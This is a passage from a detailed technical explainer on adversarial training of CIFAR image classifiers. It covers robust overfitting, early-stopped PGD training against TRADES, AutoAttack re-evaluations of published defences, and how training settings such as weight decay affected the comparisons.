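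The attack in step 3 only has to rank the checkpoints correctly. A weaker attack that overstates every checkpoint's robustness by the same amount leads to the same choice as a stronger attack, but it can mislead if it overstates some checkpoints more than others. A common compromise is to select the checkpoint with PGD and run the slower attack only at the end. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses PGD on the validation set after every epoch and AutoAttack on the finished networks.

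Selecting a checkpoint with PGD adds little to training time. At the speed recorded in the ResNet-18 logs, attacking 1,000 validation images with PGD-10 would take about 5 seconds per epoch, or 2% of the training time. Using 40 attack steps instead of 10 would raise this to roughly 8%.

Robust accuracy changes quickly after a learning rate cut, so infrequent checks can miss the peak. In the log with the cut at epoch 60, checking only every tenth epoch would have given a best value of 51.7% at epoch 69, one point below the peak at epoch 64.

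Catastrophic overfitting can happen within an epoch, so detecting it requires more frequent checks. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a method that trains against the one-step attack and checks for catastrophic overfitting every 20 batches, using one random validation batch. If the check detects it, the method switches to PGD training for a while so that the network can recover. With 128 images per batch, a common size for CIFAR-10, there would be almost 20 checks per epoch. A score from 128 images has a standard error of over 4 points, which is far too imprecise to locate a peak in robust accuracy but good enough to detect a fall towards zero.

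### The clean accuracy given up

Choosing the most robust checkpoint usually lowers clean accuracy slightly. In the ResNet-18 log with the cut at epoch 60, the checkpoint from epoch 64 had 2.2 points less clean accuracy than the final one and 4.5 points more robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues trained against the one-step attack with an ℓ∞ limit, the best checkpoint had 1.2 points less clean accuracy (86.4% instead of 87.6%) and 6.1 points more robust accuracy.

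The five steps don't account for accuracy on unaltered images. They select a checkpoint whose robust accuracy is 0.1 points higher even if that accuracy is two points lower, and with 1,000 images, 0.1 points is a single image. Someone who cares about both measures needs a different rule and should choose it before seeing the test results.

### DeepMind's protocol

Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind adopted the same idea, with some changes, for a study of more than 150 robust networks. They trained two networks for every combination of settings. During training, they measured robust accuracy on 1,024 validation images attacked with PGD-40 and kept the weights that scored highest. From each pair, they chose the network with the higher validation score and tested only that one on the full test set.

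The final test was much stronger than the attack used to select the checkpoint. It began with two versions of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, each with 100 steps and five restarts. A third attack, MultiTargeted, targeted the wrong classes one at a time, with 200 steps and ten restarts. For a WRN-28-10, the validation score peaked about 75 minutes into a 90-minute run, so stopping at the peak would have saved only about a sixth of the time.

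Taking the better of two networks probably helped very little. When Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline ten times, robust test accuracy averaged 50.80% with a spread of 0.23 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, always picking the better of two such networks would add about 0.13 points on average. The better network can't be identified reliably from the validation set, because the sampling error is several times larger than the typical difference between the two. Training a second network does protect against an unusually bad run, which would be noticeable even with 1,024 images.

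### Stopping through the schedule

A researcher can plan the learning rate so that training ends near peak robust accuracy, instead of choosing among checkpoints. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used a 110-epoch schedule that cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, which left only ten epochs for robust overfitting to develop. The paper still reported the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy.

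Pang and colleagues compiled the settings of 21 adversarial training methods and found that training length ranged from 30 to 300 epochs. They marked only two as stopping early. For the rest, the length of the schedule determined the amount of robust overfitting in the final network, whether or not the researchers intended it to.

Rice and colleagues' 50-epoch cyclic run against the one-step attack relies only on its learning-rate schedule and uses no saved checkpoints. The learning rate climbs to 0.2 over the first 20 epochs and falls to zero over the remaining 30. The run matched the best checkpoint from 200 epochs of piecewise decay. The reduction in computation is even larger relative to PGD-10 training, because each update takes about two forward and backward passes instead of eleven. But the cyclic run's final robust accuracy of 46.8% is more than six points below what the same ResNet-18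 reaches with PGD-10.

A single 200-epoch run with 200 validation checks yields 200 candidate checkpoints, but finding the right length for a cyclic run requires a separate run for each length. The cyclic schedule brings the learning rate to zero only at the end, so a checkpoint from epoch 40 of a 50-epoch run is not the network that a 40-epoch run would have produced. Comparing lengths of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 epochs takes five runs and 250 epochs in total, more than the long run that the short schedule was meant to replace. The lengths must also be compared on held-out images, since choosing the length by test accuracy inflates the result just as choosing a checkpoint that way does.

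## The direct comparison with TRADES

In 2019, the TRADES network had robust accuracy 9.6 points higher than the released PGD-trained network. But its training had stopped just after a learning-rate cut, close to its peak robust accuracy, while the PGD-trained network's training had continued well past its own peak. To remove this difference, Rice and colleagues kept the best checkpoint of a plain PGD run instead of the last, and also ran TRADES to the end of a long schedule. When early stopping was an option for both methods, TRADES no longer had higher robust accuracy.

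### What was the same and what differed

For the main comparison, Rice and colleagues took the published figure for TRADES and trained a new network with plain PGD. They used the same dataset and architecture as Zhang and colleagues and tested with the same 20-step PGD attack. The training settings were similar but not identical.

| Setting | TRADES, 2019 | Plain PGD training, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
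| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training attack | 10 steps of 0.007, limit 0.031 | 10 steps of 0.0078 (2/255), limit 0.0314 (8/255) |
| First learning rate cut | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 |
| Training length | 100 epochs in the paper, 76 in the code | 200 epochs |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Checkpoint | Epoch 76 | Highest robust accuracy on the test set |

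The training attacks are nearly the same, so the differences that could matter are the schedule, the weight decay and the choice of checkpoint. Pang and colleagues later highlighted the weight decay values in a set of slides, because small changes to weight decay can change which method performs better.

### The head-to-head figures

Early-stopped plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy under Zhang and colleagues' attack, compared with the 56.6% they had reported for TRADES. The difference is about 110 of the 10,000 test images. Accuracy on unaltered images was also higher, at 86.1% compared with 84.9%.

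Rice and colleagues then repeated the test with their own, slightly stronger PGD attack. They also retrained TRADES with its public code. The table combines these results.

| Network | Robust accuracy, Zhang and colleagues' 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, Rice and colleagues' PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training, best checkpoint | 57.7% | 56.8% |
| TRADES, published figure | 56.6% | |
| TRADES, retrained, best checkpoint | 55.9% | 55.0% |
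| Plain PGD training, end of run | | 48.6% |
| TRADES, retrained, end of run | | 49.4% |

The stronger attack lowered both methods' best figures by 0.9 points, so plain PGD training led the retrained TRADES network by 1.8 points under either attack.

The ten-step attack was stronger than the twenty-step one. The number of steps probably matters little here, since even 1,000 steps of Zhang and colleagues' attack barely lowered their network's accuracy further. The perturbation limit may explain part of the difference. The twenty-step attack's limit of 0.031 lets each colour value move by 7.9 brightness levels instead of 8. TRADES loses about 30 points of accuracy as the limit rises from zero to 8 levels, or nearly 4 points per level, so an extra tenth of a level should lower accuracy by roughly 0.4 points. The ten-step attack's larger step size may account for some of the rest.

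The introduction to the 2020 paper compares a different pair of numbers, 56.8% for plain PGD training and 56.6% for TRADES, and wrongly describes them as results against the same attack. The 56.8% comes from Rice and colleagues' own PGD-10 attack, and the 56.6% comes from the weaker 20-step attack. The mistake makes plain PGD training's lead look smaller than it is when both networks face the same attack.

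The PGD-10 results also probably come from slightly different versions of the attack. *Robust overfitting* logged its TRADES tests in the script's evaluation mode, in which the attack stops changing an image once the network misclassifies it. During training, the attack always takes all ten steps, and a late step can undo an earlier success. The 56.8% for plain PGD training appears in the training curve, so it probably comes from this slightly weaker attack. Images rarely flip back to the correct class, so this is unlikely to explain much of the 1.8-point lead.

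### TRADES also overfits

When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for 200 epochs, with learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150, its robust accuracy peaked and then fell, as it does in plain PGD training. They report robust accuracy of 55.9% at the best checkpoint and 49.4% at the end, while clean accuracy rose by about a point.

That fall of 6.5 points seems to combine results from two attacks. The 55.9% probably comes from the attack in the public TRADES code, while the log in *robust overfitting* shows that the 49.4% comes from PGD-10. The paper's appendix pairs the 49.4% with 55.0%, a fall of 5.6 points.

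Even those two figures may come from different runs. In the log, the better checkpoint is labeled epoch 76, just after the public TRADES code cuts the learning rate. In the 200-epoch schedule, the learning rate would still be at its starting value then, and the network would be well short of its peak. The exact drop is therefore uncertain, but it is about six points with either pairing.

Rice and colleagues also trained TRADES on the smaller pre-activation ResNet-18 and tried both learning rate schedules on both networks. Robust accuracy fell after its peak in three of the four combinations. The exception was the ResNet-18 with the TRADES schedule, which cuts the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90 and ends at epoch 100. A small network overfits less, and the short schedule gives it less time to overfit. The longer schedule produced a slightly better best checkpoint, so the short one only limited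 overfitting and did not improve the best result from TRADES.

### Early stopping inside the TRADES code

The TRADES paper gives a training length of 100 epochs, but the public code stops after 76. The learning rate drops at epoch 75, so the network trains for only one epoch at the lower rate. When Rice and colleagues ran the full 100 epochs, the checkpoint right after the first drop was the most robust of the run. They describe this as common and say that one epoch after the drop is often enough to reach the best robust accuracy.

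Zhang and colleagues thus published an early-stopped figure, whatever their reasons for ending the run there. They compared it with a network that had trained to the end of its schedule. That network's robust accuracy of 47.0% is typical of a network that has overfitted. Rice and colleagues' plain PGD run, for example, reached 56.8% before ending at 48.6%.

The PGD-10 results can be used to separate the effect of the method from the effect of stopping early.

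| | Best checkpoint | End of run | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 5.6 |
| TRADES minus plain PGD training | −1.8 | +0.8 | |

The choice of checkpoint changes robust accuracy by 5.6 to 8.2 points, while the choice of method changes it by less than two, and which method is ahead depends on the checkpoint. The 2019 comparison changed both at once by comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the final checkpoint of a plain PGD run. In this table, that comparison puts TRADES 6.4 points ahead, although it is behind when both methods stop early.

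The other 3.2 points of the original 9.6-point gap come from differences between the two groups' networks. The published TRADES network was 0.7 points more robust than the retrained one. The released PGD-trained network was about 2.5 points less robust than Rice and colleagues' network at the end of training, after adjusting for the stronger attack. Early stopping therefore explains about two thirds of the published gap, and the rest reflects other settings and ordinary variation between runs.

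### How secure is the lead?

The evidence that plain PGD training can match TRADES is stronger than the evidence that it is better. Each figure comes from a single network. Two TRADES networks trained by different groups differed by 0.7 points under what was probably the same attack, and plain PGD training's lead over the published TRADES figure is not much larger, at 1.1 points.

The choice of checkpoint also favoured plain PGD training in the main comparison. Rice and colleagues used the highest of 200 scores on the test set. The TRADES code always stops at the same epoch, so chance could inflate its score less, although Zhang and colleagues may have chosen that epoch after looking at test results. Rice and colleagues say the published TRADES figure relied on the best test-set performance.

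That luck adds perhaps half a point, enough to shrink the 1.1-point lead but far too little to restore TRADES's 9.6-point lead. The retrained network gives a fairer comparison because Rice and colleagues also report the checkpoint that scored best on the test set for it.

Rice and colleagues ran their validation experiment only with plain PGD training on a ResNet-18, so it does not cover this comparison. Their main result therefore depends on checkpoints chosen on the test set, even though the paper urges researchers to use validation sets.

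The learning rate schedule may also have helped plain PGD training, which had 25 more epochs at the high learning rate before its first cut. When Rice and colleagues moved the cut in their ResNet-18 runs, the best robust accuracy was 52.7% with a cut at epoch 70, 53.1% at epoch 80 and 53.3% at epoch 100. Cutting at epoch 75 instead of 100 might therefore lower robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point. Because the schedule and the weight decay both differed, the lead can't be credited to the plain PGD loss itself.

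The comparison also covers only one setting of TRADES, β = 6. Plain PGD training did better than that network on both measures, but lowering β can raise TRADES's clean accuracy, and the plain PGD loss has no equivalent parameter. To find out whether TRADES offers better trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, Rice and colleagues would have had to train it with several values of β and stop each run early.

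The experiment with ℓ2 attacks doesn't show which method is better either. TRADES reached 46.4% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint, compared with 71.6% for plain PGD training, and its clean accuracy fell from 84.3% to 66.1% by the end of the run. The public TRADES code has no ℓ2 settings for CIFAR-10, so Rice and colleagues used attack settings that had worked for plain PGD training. TRADES is otherwise competitive, so the 25-point gap suggests that these settings suited it badly.

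### A discrepancy in the architecture

Rice and colleagues say they used the same architecture as TRADES, which they describe as a Wide ResNet with depth 28 and width factor 10. Zhang and colleagues specify a WRN-34-10 in the TRADES paper, which has six more layers. If both descriptions are right, the architectures differed.

The discrepancy is most likely an error in the text, since both groups' code builds networks of depth 34. If the PGD-trained network did have only 28 layers, the result would be more impressive, because plain PGD training would have matched TRADES with a smaller network.

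Rice and colleagues posted their preprint in February 2020, and the version in the conference proceedings that July still mistakenly gives a depth of 28. It also keeps the same head-to-head figures, the mismatched pair in the introduction, and the broad claim about other methods.

### The TRADES authors' own record

In the README file for their TRADES code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues call TRADES "a new baseline method" and invite other researchers to attack their released networks. They kept adding results until at least August 2021, well over a year after Rice and colleagues' preprint, but they do not discuss early stopping or the 2020 comparison there.

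In October 2019, four months before the preprint, an attack called MultiTargeted had already reduced the released TRADES network's robust accuracy from 56.61% to 53.07%. By December 2020, the lowest reported accuracy was 52.92%. The 20-step attack in the head-to-head comparison therefore overstated this network's robustness by at least 3.7 points. It must also have overstated the PGD-trained network's robustness to some degree, and if the two amounts differed by more than a point or so, the ranking of the two networks could change.

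### One method tested, four methods cited

The abstract of the 2020 paper goes well beyond TRADES. In it, Rice and colleagues say that early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on adversarial training. The introduction cites four examples:

- TRADES.
- Logit pairing, which penalises differences between a network's raw outputs on the original and attacked images.
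- Feature denoising, which adds layers that filter noise out of the network's internal representations.
- ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it.

The *robust overfitting* README goes further, referring to "all of the algorithmic gains" under a heading that states there is no algorithmic improvement over PGD-based training.

Of the four methods, Rice and colleagues retrained only TRADES. Their CIFAR-10 results cover plain PGD training, training against the one-step attack, and TRADES. One-step training is a substitute for PGD training that takes less computation, so it doesn't help to test whether more elaborate methods improve on it. The folder of training logs also contains experiments on regularisation and data augmentation, but none on logit pairing, feature denoising or ME-Net.

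*Logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks*, a 2018 paper by Mosbach and colleagues, is a strange citation for logit pairing in a list of recent gains, because it questions whether the apparent robustness is real. If a gain comes from obstructing the attack, the remedy is to test with a better attack, and early stopping is irrelevant.

An indirect argument for the broader claim is that TRADES was widely regarded as the best method at the time, so a baseline that matches it should also match any method with a lower score. This argument holds if the other methods' scores come from the same dataset, a similar network and an equally strong attack. Published results often differ in all three, and Rice and colleagues did not compare them in a table.

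Even where the argument works, it shows only that early-stopped PGD training can match another method's reported robust accuracy, not that the other method adds nothing. If the other method's published network was trained to the end of a long schedule, it may have lost several points to robust overfitting, and an earlier checkpoint could be more robust than the baseline. Rice and colleagues checked for this with TRADES by looking at its best checkpoint as well as its last. For the other three methods, the comparison would need new training runs with early stopping for both the method and the baseline.

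## Other methods ranked against the baseline under a stronger attack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked more than 50 already trained networks from 35 papers, including the early-stopped PGD baseline. This took much less computation than retraining dozens of methods with early stopping. They used a fixed set of attacks, called AutoAttack, and changed it only for networks with random components. Their results help to separate real gains over plain PGD training from gains that came from weak testing. They can't show how much each method would benefit from early stopping, because the networks were not retrained.

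### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack combines four attacks that the user doesn't have to tune, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. With ordinary PGD, the user has to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Taking more steps doesn't fix this, because at a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations. The 1,000-step check of the TRADES network was therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seemed, and AutoAttack later lowered that network's robust accuracy by more than three further points.

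Two of the four attacks are versions of AutoPGD, which sets its own step size. The first step is twice the perturbation limit, or 16 brightness levels when the limit is 8, so the attack can cross the whole permitted range in one step. In a 100-step run, AutoPGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best perturbation found so far. The attack therefore searches widely at first, then more finely around its best result.

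One version of AutoPGD maximises the usual cross-entropy loss. This can fail on a network with very large outputs. Write z for the network's raw outputs, one per class, and p for the probabilities computed from them. The gradient of the cross-entropy for an image of class y is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the gradient is nearly zero. The computer may then round it to zero, leaving the attack without a direction to follow.

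The other version avoids this with a loss that Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest outputs. Suppose a network gives the correct class an output of 5 and two wrong classes outputs of 4 and 1. The DLR loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1), or −0.25. Multiplying all three outputs by 1,000 doesn't change the predicted class or the DLR loss, but it lowers the cross-entropy from 0.33 to a value the computer rounds to zero.

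Croce and Hein tested one such network, by Atzmon and colleagues, that classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. AutoPGD lowered its accuracy only to 79.67% with a cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with a DLR loss.

The choice of loss also mattered more than the step size on average. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy. Switching to AutoPGD lowered it to 54.00%, while switching to the DLR loss instead lowered it to 50.47%. Making both changes lowered it to 48.53%.

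AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10 it runs nine times, once for each wrong class. This left the early-stopped baseline with 53.43% robust accuracy, compared with 55.72% under untargeted DLR with five random starts.

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. At each step, it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and uses that approximation to choose the next perturbation. It succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds is within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs, not its weights or gradients. It tries random changes to square regions of the image and keeps those that bring it closer to a misclassification.

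To save time, AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. A CIFAR-10 image that is still classified correctly after all the attacks has been through 1,900 gradient-based iterations and up to 5,000 random-search queries, compared with ten steps in PGD-10.

Using different kinds of attack matters because each can fail badly on some networks. One defence, k-winners-take-all, makes the network's outputs jump abruptly as the image changes, so gradients are a poor guide for attacks. FAB broke no images on that network, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

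### The re-measured ranking

The table shows nine CIFAR-10 networks, ordered by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The reported figures come from the original papers, which used different attacks. The perturbation limit is 8/255, except for TRADES, which Croce and Hein tested at the slightly smaller limit of 0.031.

| Method | What it does | Network | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped PGD training | Keeps the most robust checkpoint | WRN-34-20 | 58% | 53.42% |
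| TRADES | Penalises changes in predictions | WRN-34-10 | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Local linearisation (Qin and colleagues) | Penalises curvature of the loss around each image | WRN-40-8 | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Metric learning (Mao and colleagues) | Pulls internal representations of the same class together | WRN-34-10 | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| YOPO | Reuses computation to make adversarial training faster | WRN-34-10 | 47.98% | 44.83% |
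| Plain PGD training (released by Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on PGD examples | WRN-34-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| MMA | Pushes decision boundaries away from the images | WRN-28-4 | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| Feature scattering | Perturbs images to spread out their internal representations | WRN-28-10 | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | Not listed | 52.8% | 26.3% |

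Feature scattering had the highest reported accuracy of the nine methods but came eighth under AutoAttack. ME-Net lost half of its reported accuracy. The early-stopped baseline's accuracy fell by 4.6 points, but it moved from second place to first.

Large drops in robust accuracy were also common outside this table. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components, across several datasets. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. The exception was local linearisation, where the two figures differ by only 0.03 points. Its developers had already tested it with a demanding form of PGD that used 200 steps and 180 restarts.

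The top three networks are within 0.6 points of each other, which is too close to rank them with confidence because a robust accuracy measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The two plain PGD networks differ much more clearly, by 9.4 points, although both trained on PGD examples with the same cross-entropy loss. A third adversarially trained network, a ResNet-50 released with a software library, scored 49.25%. A new method could therefore look like a major advance or no advance, depending on which of these networks its developers compared it with.

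Of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks without random components that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 or 0.031, only three were more robust than the early-stopped PGD baseline, and all three had used extra data. This supports the claim by Rice and colleagues about "virtually all" recent improvements much more broadly than their own comparison with TRADES did. However, the AutoAttack results include only two of the four methods that Rice and colleagues cited as examples, TRADES and ME-Net, and omit logit pairing and feature denoising. Croce and Hein also say that their survey is not exhaustive, because several researchers did not reply to their requests or could not provide a network or code.

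### Why the gains disappeared

A gain over plain PGD training can disappear for two reasons. The original comparison may have used a weak PGD network, either trained with poor settings or taken from a late checkpoint that had already overfitted. Or it may have used a weak attack, which made the new method look more robust than it was. The two problems need different remedies, and both can occur in the same comparison.

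To tell whether a method's reported gain comes from a weak baseline or a weak attack, one can compare the method with the network that Mądry and colleagues released, first on reported figures and then under AutoAttack. If the method still beats that network under AutoAttack but does not beat the early-stopped baseline, a weak baseline explains the gain. If it falls behind that network under AutoAttack, the original attack was too weak. Both explanations apply if the method's reported figure was below the early-stopped baseline's 58% and its lead over the released network disappears under AutoAttack.

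| Method | Reported lead over the released PGD network | Lead under AutoAttack | Why the gain disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | +9.4 | +9.0 | Weak baseline |
| Local linearisation | +5.8 | +8.8 | Weak baseline |
| Metric learning | +3.0 | +3.4 | Weak baseline |
| YOPO | +0.9 | +0.8 | Neither (aimed at speed) |
| MMA | +0.1 | −2.6 | Both |
| Feature scattering | +13.6 | −7.4 | Weak attack |
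| ME-Net | +5.8 | −17.7 | Both |

The leads are in percentage points. The 58% comes from a wider network than most of the others, but the classification is the same with Rice and colleagues' 56.8% for a network of width 10.

TRADES kept almost all of its lead over the released network, so Zhang and colleagues were right that their network was much more robust. The weak point was their choice of the released network as the comparison.

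Local linearisation and metric learning also kept their leads, though metric learning might have scored higher with early stopping. Pang and colleagues' list of training settings shows that Mao and colleagues trained it for 30 epochs after the first learning rate cut and did not stop early. Local linearisation had less time to overfit because its training ended ten epochs after the first cut.

Feature scattering is the clearest case of a method that looked more robust because it was tested with a weak attack, as its results under individual attacks show. Its reported accuracy was higher than the early-stopped baseline's, so switching to that baseline alone would still have left an apparent gain.

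| Network | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped PGD training | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| MMA | 50.12% | 41.74% | 42.47% | 55.53% | 41.44% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |

Square Attack, a random search that can't use gradients, was weaker than AutoPGD with cross-entropy on the baseline, as expected. It was stronger on feature scattering, which suggests that the cross-entropy gradients were misleading there. The same problem appears with ordinary PGD. Steps of a tenth of the perturbation limit left feature scattering at 67.38% accuracy, while steps 20 times larger, which make PGD behave more like a random search, lowered it to 57.31%. On the baseline, the larger steps made PGD slightly weaker.

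MMA shows a milder version of this. Switching from cross-entropy to targeted DLR lowered its accuracy by 8.4 points, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. Its reported lead over the released PGD network was only 0.1 points, and it became a deficit under the stronger attack. MMA used a much narrower network, which may explain part of its low score. The difference in width can't explain the change from lead to deficit, though, because both comparisons use the same two networks.

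ME-Net deletes pixels at random, so its gradients change from one pass to the next. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step to reduce this noise. They ran only the two AutoPGD versions, both untargeted, because FAB is unsuited to networks with random components and ME-Net is slow to run. They also used only 1,000 test images, but the resulting standard error of about 1.4 points is small compared with the 26.5-point fall in accuracy. Running two more attacks could only have lowered the accuracy further.

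YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once") is designed to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. It slightly outperformed the released PGD network, so it did this without an obvious loss of robustness. Two other methods designed for speed, "free" adversarial training and Wong, Rice and Kolter's one-step training, reached 41.47% and 43.21% robust accuracy. A researcher would judge methods like these by comparing them with early-stopped PGD training that uses the same amount of computation, because a ranking by robust accuracy alone doesn't measure how much computation they save.

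In the table of individual attacks, the early-stopped baseline leads TRADES by 1.7 points under AutoPGD with cross-entropy, but by only 0.3 under all four attacks. Attacks based on cross-entropy therefore overstate the robustness of this PGD network more than that of TRADES. The direct comparison in the 2020 paper relied on such attacks, so it was somewhat too favourable to plain PGD training.

### Network size and extra data

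The baseline's first place among the nine depends partly on the size of its network, a WRN-34-20 that is twice as wide as the TRADES network. Pang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They trained a WRN-34-10 with plain PGD, and its best checkpoint reached 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Rice and colleagues' experiments with network width suggest a similar figure. Under PGD-10, their best checkpoint was 1.4 points more robust at width 20 than at width 10. Subtracting this from the baseline's AutoAttack result gives about 52.0%.

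At equal size, TRADES is about 0.9 points ahead of plain PGD training. Part of that lead, probably about 0.4 points, comes from its smaller perturbation limit. Local linearisation is also ahead, by 0.65 points, but its network is deeper and narrower. Differences this small could come from chance or training settings. The results suggest that early-stopped PGD training comes close to the best methods of 2019, but they don't show that it beats them.

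Three networks were clearly or slightly ahead of even the larger baseline, and all had learned from more than the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Source of extra data | Network | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images (Carmon and colleagues) | WRN-28-10 | 59.53% |
| Unlabelled images (Alayrac and colleagues) | WRN-106-8 | 56.03% |
| Pre-training on other images (Hendrycks and colleagues) | WRN-28-10 | 54.92% |

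Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional images and added them to adversarial training. Their network's robust accuracy was 6.1 points higher than the early-stopped baseline's, even though the network was half as wide. Researchers have since raised robust accuracy further with additional data. But a network trained this way needs to be compared with a baseline trained on the same data. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the effect of the extra images from that of the training method.

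The baseline's lead also depends on the threat model. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' network fell from a reported 71.6% to 67.68% under the stronger attack, which placed it third of five. The two networks ahead of it were ResNet-50s, which are larger than the pre-activation ResNet-18 that Rice and colleagues used.

### The baseline's fall on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, the baseline's accuracy fell from the reported 28.1% to 18.95% under the stronger attack. This drop is a third of the reported figure and, in percentage points, twice the drop on CIFAR-10. At first sight, Rice and colleagues seem to have used a very weak attack on this dataset.

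A more likely explanation is that the network Croce and Hein tested was not the early-stopped one. Rice and colleagues reported these figures for their two checkpoints:

| CIFAR-100 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 52.7% | 28.1% |
| Final checkpoint | 54.1% | 21.4% |
| Network tested by Croce and Hein | 53.83% | 20.57% |

The first two rows use PGD-10, and the last row uses AutoPGD with cross-entropy. The tested network resembles the final checkpoint on both measures. If it were the best checkpoint, the stronger attack would have to lower its accuracy by 7.5 points more than PGD-10 did, but on CIFAR-10 the corresponding difference was only about one point. Neither paper says which checkpoint the released file contained, so it is an inference that it was the final one.

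If it is right, most of the drop on CIFAR-100 comes from robust overfitting, and the change of attack accounts for only about two and a half points. The early-stopped network would then have scored well above 18.95%. Anyone who uses this entry as a baseline risks repeating the 2019 mistake of comparing a new method with a PGD network that trained for too long.

### AutoAttack's standing in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test for classifiers like those in the ranking. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Researchers also use AutoAttack in work on other topics, such as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a privacy study that uses it to measure the robustness of networks.

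Later attacks have improved only slightly on AutoAttack for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, wrote a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding the one that breaks the most additional images per iteration. On 45 leading networks from RobustBench, the resulting sets matched or beat existing ones in all but one case. But for the leading CIFAR-10 networks, the new figures were within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's.

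Croce and Hein intended AutoAttack as a minimum test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains how its leaderboard allows for AutoAttack's weaknesses. The leaderboard excludes networks with random components, networks whose gradients are generally zero, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for every input, because no standard attack tests these reliably. ME-Net would therefore not qualify. The leaderboard also flags results that may be unreliable and has a separate column for the lowest accuracy found by any attack. The organisers promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack consistently outperformed it with similar computation.

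New kinds of defences can still make AutoAttack's results misleading, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls AutoAttack the "de facto gold standard" but shows how one recent type of defence defeats it. This defence gives each class a second, dummy output, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of ten. Training steers attacked images towards the dummy output of their own class, and the network counts a dummy prediction as the corresponding real class.

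A dummy-class defence gives each class a second, dummy output that also counts as that class. AutoAttack alters the image to make any other output larger than the true class's main output. Often the easiest one to raise is the true class's dummy, so the network still gives the right answer and the attack fails. Yu and colleagues' attack lowers both of the true class's outputs together, which pushes the image into a wrong class. It reduced the measured robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%. Plain PGD training and TRADES have no dummy outputs, so this weakness doesn't affect their AutoAttack results.

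## How much of the result came from weight decay and other settings

Early stopping doesn't fully explain why plain PGD training overtook TRADES, so something besides the checkpoint must have differed. Pang and colleagues pointed out that the TRADES code also stops early, so stopping the baseline early should have removed its disadvantage without putting it ahead. They also noted that Rice and colleagues' network was more robust than the one Mądry and colleagues had released, even at the end of its run, when robust overfitting had already made it less robust.

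The code for TRADES and the new baseline differed in three ways that could have affected the result. Weight decay was 0.0002 for TRADES and 0.0005 for the new baseline. The training attacks also started from different kinds of random noise, and the network's normalisation layers ran in different modes during the attack. Weight decay changed robust accuracy by several percentage points, although researchers had mostly treated it as a detail.

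### The settings of 21 methods

These differences were typical of the field. The table shows how often each value appears among the 21 methods for which Pang and colleagues also compiled training lengths.

| Setting | Values and number of methods |
|---|---|
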